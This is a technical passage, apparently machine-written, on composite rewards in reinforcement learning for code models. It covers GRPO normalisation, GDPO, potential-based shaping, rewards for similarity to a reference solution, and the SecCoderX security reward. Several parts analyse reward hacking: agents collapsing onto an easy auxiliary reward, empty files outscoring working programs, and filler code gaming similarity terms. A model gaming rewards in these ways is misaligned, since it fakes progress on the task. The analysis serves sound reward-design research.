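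Yet all eleven runs that kept the extra reward under standard GRPO collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly but ended up completing almost no tasks. Wang had preregistered the prediction that the weight would make no difference, and weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 gave final success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. Removing only GRPO's division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of training without the extra reward.

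Results in code generation should be less extreme than Wang's. Wang's software normalised over every step of every run in a group, up to 200 values, which allowed advantages of 7 to 9. In a group of four programs, an advantage can't exceed 1.73. Wang's prediction reward was also easy to exploit, because an agent could earn it by staying where nothing changes. But a similarity term is easy to exploit too, since a model can copy the reference's structure without making the program work.

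### Variants that keep the weight in force

One remedy is to leave out the division. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *GDPO* that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Zichen Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO both do this. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division helped when rewards were dense and noisy but made little difference when they were sparse and exact. A similarity score is dense and is a very noisy guide to correctness.

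Removing GRPO's division by the spread of rewards can also do harm. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. The model produced the right format 76% of the time when trained with standard GRPO and 0% when trained without the division. One possible reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Dividing by the spread strengthens the smaller reward in groups where every response gets the same score on the larger one, which is useful if the model needs to learn the behavior that earns the smaller reward.

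A trainer can also discard groups in which every program has the same test result, as *FrogNano* does. The filter has to check $C$ alone, because the composite rewards in such a group usually differ. In Wang's experiments, skipping the failed groups reduced the deficit only to 9.9 points.

The gated form and the product avoid the problem on hard prompts, since programs in a group that all fail get the same reward. But the gated form still has the problem on easy prompts. If every program passes, $\lambda$ cancels and training ranks the programs by similarity alone, at full strength.

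Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, describe this effect in training on mathematics. They treated the most common answer in each group as correct and gave the responses that agreed with it a small bonus or penalty based on the model's token probabilities. The adjustment was at most 0.05, compared with a gap of 2 between agreeing and disagreeing responses. In unanimous groups, however, the adjustment's weight approximately cancelled, so keeping it small did not limit its effect. The better of their two scoring rules still raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.08 points, so the amplification isn't necessarily harmful, but the auxiliary score has to be good enough to guide some updates by itself.

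#### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues propose a different solution, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization). It computes a separate advantage for each reward, multiplies each by its weight and adds them:

$$A = w_C A_C + w_S A_S$$

GDPO adds the correctness advantage $A_C$ and the similarity advantage $A_S$, each multiplied by its weight, then normalises the totals across the whole batch of prompts. If all the programs in one group fail, $A_C$ is zero but $w_S$ still scales $A_S$, so a small weight gives that group a small update compared with the others. This works only if test results vary somewhere in the batch. If every program in the batch fails, only similarity contributes to the totals, and the final normalisation cancels its weight. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), which extends GDPO by adjusting weights as the model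 masters each objective, gives the algebra for a single reward.

A weight chosen for an ordinary sum can be too large for GDPO. In the group with one correct program at $S = 0.2$ and three failures at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, setting both weights to 1 gives the correct program a total of 1.73 − 1.34 = 0.39 before the batch step, while the most similar failure gets −0.58 + 1.34 = 0.76. With the correctness weight still at 1, the correct program ranks first only if $w_S$ is below about 0.86. With an ordinary sum, any $w_S$ below 1 guarantees that a correct program ranks above a failure.

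The group also tested whether changing a weight has the expected effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. In a similar run on a smaller model, it reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness temporarily fell. On the larger model, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME, a competition exam, by no more than 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit. GDPO showed the same insensitivity as GRPO, so cancellation can't be the whole explanation. The group attributes the insensitivity to one reward being easier to earn than the other.

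They then gated the length reward, paying it only for correct answers.

| Training | Length reward | AIME accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | ungated | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | ungated | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the gate beat the untrained model's accuracy. When the gate was used, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 also steadily loosened the limit. GRPO gained less from the gate, and its accuracy fell slightly on three of the other four benchmarks.

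The same paper reports a coding experiment with a reward for the share of tests passed and a gated length reward. Some runs add a third reward for programs that compile and run without errors. These are the results on CodeContests, a set of contest problems.

| Training | Tests passed | Responses over the limit | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47.3% | 83.0% | 29.7% |
| GRPO, two rewards | 63.2% | 14.2% | 14.1% |
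| GDPO, two rewards | 65.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 65.6% | 19.3% | 3.9% |
| GDPO, three rewards | 65.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% |

The third reward greatly reduced errors but weakened length control, more so under GRPO. The pattern varied between benchmarks, and the share of overlong responses fell on Codeforces problems. The length limit applied to the whole response, including the reasoning, not just the program.

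### Terms that are the same for every program

A term that adds the same amount to every rollout contributes nothing. The group's mean rises by that amount, the deviations stay the same, and so do the advantages. *SecureCodeRL* illustrates how a security term can end up in this position. Its reward is

$$R = 0.6\,F + 0.4\,B$$

where $F$ is a graded score for running and passing tests, and $B$ is a score from the analyser Bandit that equals 1 when there are no findings. In the pilot evaluation, with 20 prompts for each of four models, every program was clean under Bandit. The security term therefore added 0.4 to every reward and could not separate one program from another.

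The average rewards were 0.40 for three of the models and 0.41 for the fourth, so almost the whole figure was the constant. (These averages seem to use the plain share of tests passed for $F$. With the graded score, the model whose programs parsed 45% of the time would have averaged at least 0.45.)

*SecureCodeRL* used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. The prediction can learn to include a constant term, so the term largely cancels here too. The paper doesn't report how often the security term varied during training, but findings were probably rare. In its benchmark of three larger models, between 96.3% and 99.7% of programs had no findings. At those rates, a group of 16 would contain no flagged program 55% to 95% of the time. Contest problems seldom require risky constructs, and prompts designed to provoke vulnerabilities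 would make the term vary more.

When the security score does vary, these weights can give an empty file a higher reward than a program that passes every test. An empty file parses and runs without error, which earns $F = 0.4$, and Bandit finds nothing in it, so its reward is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64. A program that passes every test but has the lowest possible security score earns 0.60.

A factor shared by every correct answer in a group also cancels, as *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for a bonus that multiplies their rewards equally. Similarly, if all the correct programs in a group have the same similarity score, the gated form reduces to the test result alone.

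### Weights that change during training

A designer may want a term to matter only at one stage of training. *Kimi k1.5* delays its length penalty, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gradually raises the weight of an auxiliary reward. There is a theoretical argument for doing the opposite. PIES, a method described in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), shrinks the auxiliary reward as training proceeds. Only the main objective remains by the end, so it alone determines the best policy (the rule by which the model chooses its output).

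Gradual schedules work poorly with GRPO when every rollout fails, because any weight above zero has nearly the same effect. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is $10^{-6}$, the weight in the example with four failed programs would have to fall to about 0.0000045 before the advantages halved. When Wang lowered the weight gradually, training still collapsed, and the weight was about 0.068 when performance began to decline. Withdrawing the reward completely while performance was still improving prevented the collapse. A rising schedule has a similar problem, because the term determines the advantages in these groups as soon as its weight rises above zero.

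#### Constraints with a learned multiplier

Instead of choosing a weight, a designer can choose an acceptable level of similarity, $s_0$, and let training find the weight. The task is then to maximise the average of $C$ while keeping the average of $S$ at or above $s_0$. The usual method keeps the reward $C + \lambda S$ and adjusts $\lambda$, now called a Lagrange multiplier, after each batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(s_0 - \bar{S})\bigr)$$

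Here $\bar{S}$ is the batch's average similarity and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. For example, if $s_0 = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a batch with an average similarity of 0.3 raises $\lambda$ by 0.02, and one with an average of 0.6 lowers it by 0.01. If the programs stay similar enough without the similarity term, its weight falls to zero.

The constraint applies to an average, so close copies on some prompts can offset very different programs on others. If the model can't reach $s_0$, $\lambda$ keeps growing, and once it exceeds 1, a similar but wrong program can outscore a correct one. Capping $\lambda$ prevents this, but the model then misses the target. With GRPO, the trainer also has to normalise $C$ and $S$ separately or leave out the division, because otherwise $\lambda$ cancels in groups where every program fails.

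Constraints suit security well when tests are available. For example, a trainer could maximise the share of tests passed while keeping the rate of flagged programs below 5%. An empty file would satisfy the constraint but earn nothing from the tests.

### Potential-based shaping

An auxiliary reward can also guide training without changing which policy is best. The classic example of the danger is a learner that had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It earned extra reward for moving towards the goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it rode in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of auxiliary reward that rules this out:

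$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An action $a$ takes the learner from state $s$ to state $s'$. When a model writes code, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. The potential $\Phi$ assigns each state a number, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a reward, and moving back loses it, so leaving a state and returning to it gains nothing.

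The theorem holds for any potential and any environment of this kind. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other reward for moving between states may change the best policy. The proof is short. Over a sequence of $N$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the total as

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

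where $U$ is the total without shaping. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the learner does. The final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ is not, so in tasks that end it has to be zero. Grześ gives an example in which one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The worthless ending then wins for any $\gamma$ above about 0.10.

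Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 paper, adds that if $\gamma = 1$, every policy must eventually reach an end state. In tasks that never end, the potential must be bounded and $\gamma$ must be below 1. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews later extensions that let the potential change during training, as long as each step uses the old state's potential when the agent leaves it and the new state's potential when the agent arrives. But the original guarantee no longer follows if the potential depends on the learner's own internal quantities. Wang's prediction reward had the form of a difference in potential, but the potential depended on the agent's own predictions.

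The guarantee applies to the best policy, not the policy a finite training run finds. It also doesn't cover the similarity terms in composite rewards, which score a finished program. Suppose a three-line program has a similarity of 0.3 after its first line, 0.6 after its second and 0.8 after its third. With $\gamma = 1$ and a starting potential of 0, the shaping rewards are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. If the potential stays at 0.8 when the program ends, they add up to 0.8, the same as adding $\lambda S$ with $\lambda = 1$. This non-zero final potential can change the best policy.

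If the potential drops to zero at the end, a final reward of −0.8 brings the total to 0. Every other program for the prompt also totals 0, so the term has no effect in GRPO's usual form, which gives each program one reward. Potential-based shaping can help only if the algorithm gives separate credit to individual steps, such as an agent's successive revisions of a program. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the reward the learner can still expect from each state. For code, that is the chance that an unfinished program will end up passing its tests, and similarity to a reference is at best a rough estimate of it.

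## Rewarding closeness to a known correct solution

Similarity to a reference solution is a rough guide to correctness, but it may be better than a test result that is always zero. PPOCoder (Shojaee and colleagues, 2023) was based on this reasoning, and later methods have applied it to bug fixes in real projects and to diffusion models.

### PPOCoder

PPOCoder adds three scores for the finished program and subtracts a KL penalty:

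$$R = R_{\text{cs}} + R_{\text{ast}} + R_{\text{dfg}} - \beta R_{\text{kl}}$$

$R_{\text{cs}}$ is the test or compiler result on the graded scale from −1 to +1. $R_{\text{ast}}$ and $R_{\text{dfg}}$ measure how closely the generated program's syntax tree and data flow match those of a correct program, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

Shojaee and colleagues chose this design partly because feedback was sparse. Before reinforcement learning, the largest model they trained, a 770-million-parameter version of CodeT5, solved only 1.3% of APPS problems with one attempt. If every problem had that success rate, all five programs sampled for a problem would fail 94% of the time. They also used the KL penalty to limit drift from the original model.

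The three program scores have equal weight, which matters most when there are no tests. The table shows the scores for two versions of the earlier example `larger`, excluding the KL penalty.

| Version | Tree + data flow | Reward with tests | Reward with compiler only |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<` for `>` (wrong) | 2.00 | 1.70 | 3.00 |
| `return max(a, b)` (correct) | 0.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 |

The correct program scores slightly higher than the wrong one when the code is tested, but much lower when it is only compiled. Two of the paper's three tasks, code completion and translation between programming languages, had no tests during training.

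#### Completion and translation

For code completion, the researchers trained a 220-million-parameter CodeT5 to predict the last 25 tokens of Python methods and tested it on 5,000 methods.

| Model | Exact match | Edit similarity | Compiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 42.61% | 69% (68.54) | 52.14% |
| CodeT5 with PPOCoder | 42.63% | 69% (69.22) | 97.68% |

Shojaee and colleagues argue that the gain did not come from simple, arbitrary code that compiles easily, because edit similarity and exact match stayed about the same. That argument seems right, though limited. If the model had learned to end every method with a trivial line, its completions would have become less similar to the originals. The model also has little opportunity to produce an empty program, since it receives the beginning of each method.

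But the same figures suggest that the training mostly repaired syntax. The originals all compile, so exact matches should too. That means only about 17% of the other completions compiled before training, and about 96% did afterwards. The number of exact matches rose by about one in 5,000. Nobody ran the completed methods, so it is unknown how many of the newly compilable ones worked.

In translation from Java to Python, the compilation rate rose from 60.6% to 92.1%, and CodeBLEU rose from 75.98 to 76.65. The researchers credit the KL penalty with preventing short, easily compiled programs. CodeBLEU is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it includes the two structural scores that training rewarded. It also fell in some cases, such as Python to C, a pair with very little training data, where it dropped from 56.83 to 52.15 while the compilation rate rose from 70.8% to 95.8%.

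A second translation benchmark, TransCoder, gives more conclusive evidence because it has tests. The researchers removed the functions that overlapped with their training data, about 30% of the total, and evaluated the model on the rest without further training.

| Outcome | CodeT5 | With PPOCoder |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 31.9% | 56.3% |
| does not compile | 43.2% | 13.3% |
| crashes | 11.1% | 11.5% |
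| fails a test | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| runs out of time | 4.1% | 5.6% |

Compilation failures fell by 29.9 points and correct translations rose by 24.4, so roughly four-fifths of the improvement in compilation became working code. Trivial programs that merely compile could not have produced the rise in correct translations. Training used no tests, only the compiler, the similarity scores and the KL penalty.

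#### Which terms helped

To separate the effects of the terms, Shojaee and colleagues trained several versions of the model to translate Java to Python and compared their compilation rates. All versions kept the KL penalty.

| Similarity terms | Without compiler signal | With compiler signal |
|---|---|---|
| data flow | 67.4% | 73.2% |
| tree | 80.1% | 87.4% |
| both | 87.9% | 92.1% |

The tree score helped more than the data-flow score, and together they produced most of the improvement. Adding the compiler signal to them raised the result by only 4.2 points, even though the evaluation measured compilation.

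Unsurprisingly, a score for grammatical structure improves grammar. The order reversed when the researchers measured correctness instead. They trained the models on APPS, where $R_{\text{cs}}$ came from tests, and evaluated them on MBPP, a set of short Python problems.

| Reward | Compiles | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| no reinforcement learning | 50.1% | 3.4% |
| tests | 71.2% | 16.4% |
| tests and data flow | 75.4% | 21.2% |
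| tests and tree | 90.2% | 18.3% |
| tests and both | 96.5% | 26.1% |

Adding the two similarity terms to the tests and the KL penalty raised pass@1 by 9.7 points. This is the paper's strongest evidence for structural similarity, because the tests that measured the gain were independent of the similarity scores. On APPS itself, the full method reached only 1.74%, against 1.71% for CodeRL, an earlier method that also learned from tests. The models were small, and almost every attempt failed. A current model would fail this often only on much harder problems, where the correct solutions may be longer and more varied.

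### Similarity between patches

Tests are expensive to run on large projects, because each project needs its own software environment. In 2025, researchers at Meta avoided this cost with a method called SWE-RL. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on real GitHub issues and rewarded it for proposing a patch similar to the one the developers had accepted. A badly formatted answer got −1. Any other answer got a text-similarity score from Python's *difflib* module:

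$$S = \frac{2M}{T}$$

$T$ is the combined length of the two texts and $M$ is the total length of their matching blocks. The procedure finds the longest run common to both texts, then searches for more matches on either side of it.

This score does not account for grammar. In the body of `larger`, the version with the reversed comparison matches eight of the reference's nine tokens and scores 0.89. The correct version with `max` scores 0.25 or 0.38, depending on the order in which the programs are compared.

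Comparing patches instead of whole files at least avoids the high score that an unrepaired file would earn.

The Meta team also tried an all-or-nothing reward, which gave 1 for an exact match with the developers' patch and 0 for any other well-formatted answer. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues with tests, the model trained on graded similarity fixed 34.8% of the issues and the model trained on exact matches fixed 29.0%. Both models received the files that needed editing. They produced well-formatted patches about equally often, so the advantage probably came from partial credit. A patch that edits the right function with slightly different code gets a high reward under graded similarity but none under exact matching. The experiment did not compare similarity with a reward based on running the tests.

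*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a recipe that uses both kinds of reward. For programming contests, where tests are cheap, the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. For repairs to real projects, the recipe replaces tests with similarity, since the need to manage many isolated environments had held earlier work to about 10,000 training tasks. The repair reward is

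$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the text matches the correct patch exactly} \\ 0 & \text{if the code is unchanged} \\ -1 & \text{if the patch cannot be parsed} \\ s_{\text{sem}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s_{\text{sem}}$ is a score for similarity of meaning. In an ablation, this score gave better results than text similarity, which was an unreliable guide when it fell below 0.5. That fits the example of `max`. A high text score usually means that the model found nearly the same fix, while a low one may belong to a bad patch or to a good patch written differently.

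Structural scores are another way to look past wording. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) compares security patches with human ones by BLEU, syntax tree, data flow and control flow, which is the order in which statements can run. Its aim is to reward equivalent fixes over identical text. The combination should tolerate new variable names and small rearrangements. A fix that works in a different way will still have a different tree and different flows, so it can still lose reward. (The paper rejects one precise measure, the edit distance between whole graphs, as too slow to compute during training.)

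### Five rewards on the same model

Ouyang and colleagues compared similarity with other rewards by training DiffuCoder and its sister model, Dream-Coder, with one reward at a time, keeping the trainer and settings fixed. The problems came from AceCode, a public dataset with tests and solutions. The similarity reward combined the tree and token cosines described earlier, with most of the weight on the tree. These are the results for DiffuCoder after training on the dataset's hardest problems.

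| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |
| Pylint | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| code can be extracted | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| syntax is valid | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |

Rewarding similarity to a reference solution scored 11.8 points higher than rewarding test results on HumanEval and slightly lower on the other two benchmarks. A reward based on Pylint, which needs no reference solution, scored higher than the similarity reward on all three.

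In the fourth row, a reward that only checks whether the answer contains extractable code reached 65.2 on HumanEval, within half a point of the similarity reward, despite having no information about the correct solution. Much of the apparent benefit of similarity on HumanEval may therefore come from more consistent formatting, or from the absence of whatever held back the model trained on tests. The comparison doesn't include the models before this training, so it isn't clear whether 53.9 was a gain or a loss. On MBPP, the similarity reward scored 2.5 points higher than the extraction check, so similarity may still contribute something.

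Requiring all three samples to pass also magnifies differences in consistency. If each sample passes independently 90% of the time, the score is 73%, and at 95% it is 86%. The group used one random seed, so gaps of a point or two may not be meaningful.

Rewarding similarity did better with Dream-Coder, which scored 70.3, 62.5 and 7.5 on the three benchmarks, against 69.1, 61.9 and 3.6 when rewarded for passing tests. But the extraction check again did better than either on LiveCodeBench, at 8.1.

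#### Easy and hard training problems

Ouyang and colleagues divided AceCode into easy, medium and hard problems according to how often an existing model solved them. After training on the easy problems, similarity scored 63.2 on HumanEval, the highest of any single reward. On the hard problems, Pylint was best, and on the medium ones, combinations of rewards did well. They conclude that similarity is more useful on easier tasks.

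This finding concerns the training problems, not the benchmarks, and it is about which reward came first. It doesn't mean that easy problems made similarity work better, because DiffuCoder scored higher on HumanEval after training with similarity on the hard problems (65.7) than on the easy ones (63.2).

The pattern still has a plausible explanation. An easy problem often has one obvious solution, so most correct programs resemble the reference. A hard problem may have several good algorithms and many wrong programs that look like one of them. This weakens the usual argument for rewarding similarity, which is that it helps when tests provide no signal. That happens on hard problems, where similarity is probably least informative about correctness.

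#### Adding similarity to tests

A designer would usually add similarity to a test reward rather than replace the tests with it. Ouyang and colleagues also tried this, adding similarity to a reward that combined tests with the extraction and syntax checks.

| Model | Similarity term | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | no | 53.0 | 57.9 | 10.7 |
| DiffuCoder | yes | 49.6 | 55.8 | 8.4 |
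| Dream-Coder | no | 67.1 | 61.0 | 9.3 |
| Dream-Coder | yes | 70.9 | 62.5 | 9.3 |

The same term lowered all three scores on DiffuCoder and raised two of them on Dream-Coder. The group suggests that extra terms interfere when the test reward is already informative, as with DiffuCoder, and help when it is sparse, as with Dream-Coder. However, the test reward stays close to zero in their own training curves for DiffuCoder, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

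Their other explanation, that a model can raise its total reward through the easy terms without solving more problems, is more convincing. As they added terms, the total rose, but nearly all of the rise came from the easy terms, and the test component stayed low and noisy. The previous section's calculations predict this for any ungated sum in which most groups contain no passing program. They recommend calibrated weights, normalisation or gating, but did not test them.

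### Data flow with a small weight

PPOCoder's similarity scores can add up to 2, while the gap between passing every test and failing one is 1.3. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, chose much more cautious weights. Their framework lets the designer add optional rewards for a particular field, and one of the options is data-flow match with a correct solution. For general Python they used

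$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{tests}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{dfg}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{syntax}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{lint}}$$

plus a KL penalty. $R_{\text{lint}}$ comes from Ruff, a static analyser for Python. If each score lies between 0 and 1, a program that fails its tests can earn at most 0.3 and one that passes earns at least 0.7, so similarity can never lift a wrong program above a correct one.

Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 5,000 examples. Its pass@1 rose from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP and from 41.3% to 55.6% on MBPP+, which has more tests per problem. The gains are large, but the paper compares the model only before and after training. The reward weighted tests seven times as heavily as data flow, so tests may account for nearly all of the improvement. The researchers acknowledge that the framework still needs ablations.

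The framework also assigns rewards to individual tokens. When a linter flags a line, the framework penalizes the tokens responsible. When a score has no particular location, as with a test result, the framework spreads it evenly over the code. The researchers list length bias in these rewards as a problem for future work. For example, if a positive score is repeated at every token, a longer program gets a larger total reward, which encourages bloat.

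### Is this imitation by another route?

A trainer who has correct solutions can train the model to reproduce them through supervised fine-tuning, which needs no sampling, tests or reward. A similarity reward that pushes the model towards the same solutions may just be a slow and noisy way of doing the same thing.

The two objectives do differ. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of one exact text, $y^*$, while a similarity reward raises the average score of the programs the model writes itself:

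$$\text{imitation: } \max\; \log p(y^* \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{similarity: } \max\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[\,S(y, y^*)\,]$$

Suppose the model writes `larger` exactly like the reference 1% of the time, with other parameter names 50% of the time, and with `max` 49% of the time. Imitation makes the exact copy more likely and the other two versions less likely. A tree score ignores names, so it rates the first two versions equally, and training on it steers the model away from `max` and toward the reference's algorithm without changing how it names parameters.

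PPOCoder tests fairly directly whether rewarding similarity to reference programs adds anything to imitating them. Shojaee and colleagues started from models that had already been trained to imitate the references. In Java-to-Python translation, the compilation rate at that point was 60.6%. Training on the two similarity scores with the KL penalty, using the same references and no compiler signal, raised it to 87.9%. So the similarity reward taught the model something that imitation had not, at least about syntax.

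One likely reason is that during imitation, the model always predicts the next token from a correct beginning. When it writes a program alone, it has to continue from its own mistakes, and reinforcement learning trains it in that situation.

Shojaee and colleagues also argue that too much token-by-token imitation leads to memorisation. CodeRL keeps an imitation objective during reinforcement learning, while PPOCoder uses the KL penalty instead. After training on APPS, PPOCoder solved 68.2% of MBPP problems within 80 attempts and CodeRL solved 63.0%. The two methods also use different learning algorithms, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. Similarly, the Meta team's SWE-RL model improved on five kinds of task outside the training data, including mathematics and general language understanding, while a model trained by supervised fine-tuning got worse on average.

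#### When every attempt fails

The strongest reply concerns problems that the model can't yet solve. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They cut each solution into steps. The model received the problem and DeepSeek-R1's steps so far, reasoned about them, and then wrote the next step. The reward was the same *difflib* score that SWE-RL uses, applied only to the step, so the model was free to reason in its own way.

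Supervised fine-tuning on these solutions made the model worse, and rewarding correct final answers gave only marginal gains. Rewarding similar steps did substantially better than both, and rewarding similar steps first and correct final answers afterwards worked best. Deng and colleagues report that the method also beat strong baselines when they applied it to software-engineering agents.

GRPO amplifies tiny differences in reward, so the researchers also discard groups whose steps all have nearly the same similarity and sample others until the batch is full.

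This is good evidence that similarity can provide a useful signal when correct answers are too rare to learn from. Whole programs may not benefit as much. A single step is short, and the expert's earlier steps have already fixed the approach, so the reward has fewer good alternatives to penalise. A program written from scratch can differ from the reference starting with the first line and still be correct.

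#### Where the objection holds

The reply addresses how the model learns, but the objection still applies to the result. Training a model to maximise similarity to a reference does not reward it for finding a better program. Deng and colleagues cite research on the same limits in ordinary imitation, where the student cannot exceed the teacher's ability and can overfit to the teacher's particular flaws.

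Maximizing a structural score can give a worse result than perfect imitation, which reproduces the correct solution. A model may still get a perfect tree score when it writes that solution with a comparison reversed. Text similarity avoids this problem because only an exact copy scores 1, but that makes the result of maximizing it even closer to that of imitation.

The reference solution may not be correct. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) describes a method for problems without known solutions. The method groups the model's own programs by the structure of their syntax trees and uses the groups to choose a target. Other programs then earn reward for textual similarity to that target. If the model makes the same mistake in most of its programs, the target will probably contain it, and training will make it more common.

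These findings favour rewarding similarity only temporarily. Masud and colleagues recommend it only as a way to reduce reward sparsity, in agreement with the final tests. The training order that worked best for Deng and colleagues also drops the similarity reward, switching to a reward for final answers once the model can sometimes succeed without it.

A known solution can also help without entering the reward. Ouyang and colleagues showed DiffuCoder part of the reference solution during training, let it fill in the rest, and scored the result with tests. They gave no hints during evaluation. With a random quarter of the tokens revealed, the model scored 68.1 on HumanEval, 60.9 on MBPP and 16.3 on LiveCodeBench, better than with the similarity reward on all three. Hints make a passing program more likely, so the model earns reward more often, and a program that passes isn't penalized for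 differing from the reference. The benefit depends heavily on how much is revealed. With half of the tokens revealed at random, the HumanEval score fell to 54.5, about the same as with no hints.

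## Security training with both terms: the SecCoderX experiment

Wu and colleagues designed SecCoderX (February 2026) for security training without tests or known correct solutions. Its reward combines a vulnerability detector with length and similarity terms that compare each rollout with the answer the model gave before training.

### Tasks without tests

Wu and colleagues generated their roughly 24,000 tasks automatically, without tests. They started with public vulnerability-detection datasets, which contain labelled examples of vulnerable code but not the requests that might have led someone to write it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read each vulnerable example and proposed five or ten kinds of software in which similar code could appear. For a sample of these, a language model then wrote a coding task likely to lead to the same weakness without mentioning it.

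One example was a C function that reads a directory setting and may follow a file link without checking where it leads. One of the resulting tasks is to write a Python function that creates a folder for build results and must keep it inside a given workspace.

Wu and colleagues considered commercial language models too expensive for judging whether each program worked, and open ones too unreliable. They instead compared each program with the original model's answer, because a program close to it in length and structure probably still does the same thing. During training with GRPO, the model generated ten rollouts for each task.

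### The reward formula

The reward has four parts:

$$r = f + v + \ell + v\,\ell\,(1 + a)$$

The format reward $f$ is 1 if the program sits inside a marked code block and 0 otherwise. The vulnerability reward $v$ is 2 if the detector considers the program secure and 0 if it does not. The similarity score $a$ is CodeBLEU's tree score, between 0 and 1. The length reward $\ell$ depends on $\Delta$, the change in the number of lines relative to the original answer:

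$$\ell = \begin{cases} 1 & -30\% \le \Delta \le +50\% \\ -0.5 & -50\% < \Delta < -30\% \\ -2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The band allows more growth than shrinkage because security fixes tend to add code.

The last part of the formula multiplies security, length and similarity, so the total is hard to predict at a glance. The table shows the total for some cases, all with correct formatting.

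| Program | v | ℓ | a | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| secure, in band, similar | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| secure, in band, nothing in common with the reference | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| vulnerable, in band | 0 | 1 | any | 2 |
| secure, 40% shorter | 2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| vulnerable, 40% shorter | 0 | −0.5 | any | 0.5 |
| vulnerable, out of band | 0 | −2 | any | −1 |
| secure but empty | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
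| secure, 80% longer, dissimilar | 2 | −2 | 0.1 | −3.4 |
| secure, 80% longer, similar | 2 | −2 | 0.9 | −6.6 |

An empty file scores lower than any program in the band, even a vulnerable one, so the formula removes the incentive a detector alone would create to output nothing. A false alarm from the detector cuts the first program's reward from 7.6 to 2.

Similarity affects the reward only when the program is secure. If all rollouts for a task are vulnerable and in the band, they all score 2 and GRPO makes no update, whereas a plain sum would rank them by similarity. If all rollouts are secure and in the band, the reward is $6 + 2a$, and similarity alone determines the update. These groups should become more common as training succeeds, so the pressure to preserve the original answer's structure probably grows during the run.

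The second row is a weak point because a program made of harmless filler lines, with the right length and no resemblance to the reference, would score 6. A real attempt with $a = 0.8$ scores higher on average only if it is secure more than 71% of the time. The results don't suggest that any model learned to do this. A model that already writes sensible code would rarely produce such a program by chance, so GRPO would have little to reinforce.

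### Programs outside the band

The last four rows of the table look wrong. Among programs that are far too long, the formula ranks vulnerable code above secure code, and among the secure ones it prefers those that resemble the reference less. Both results come from multiplying by a negative number. For two programs of the same length, the secure one's lead over the vulnerable one is

$$2 + 2\,\ell\,(1 + a)$$

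Inside the band, the lead is $4 + 2a$. For a moderate deletion it is $1 - a$, which is small but not negative. Outside the band it is $-2 - 4a$, so a secure program loses at least 2 points for being secure, and more as its similarity increases.

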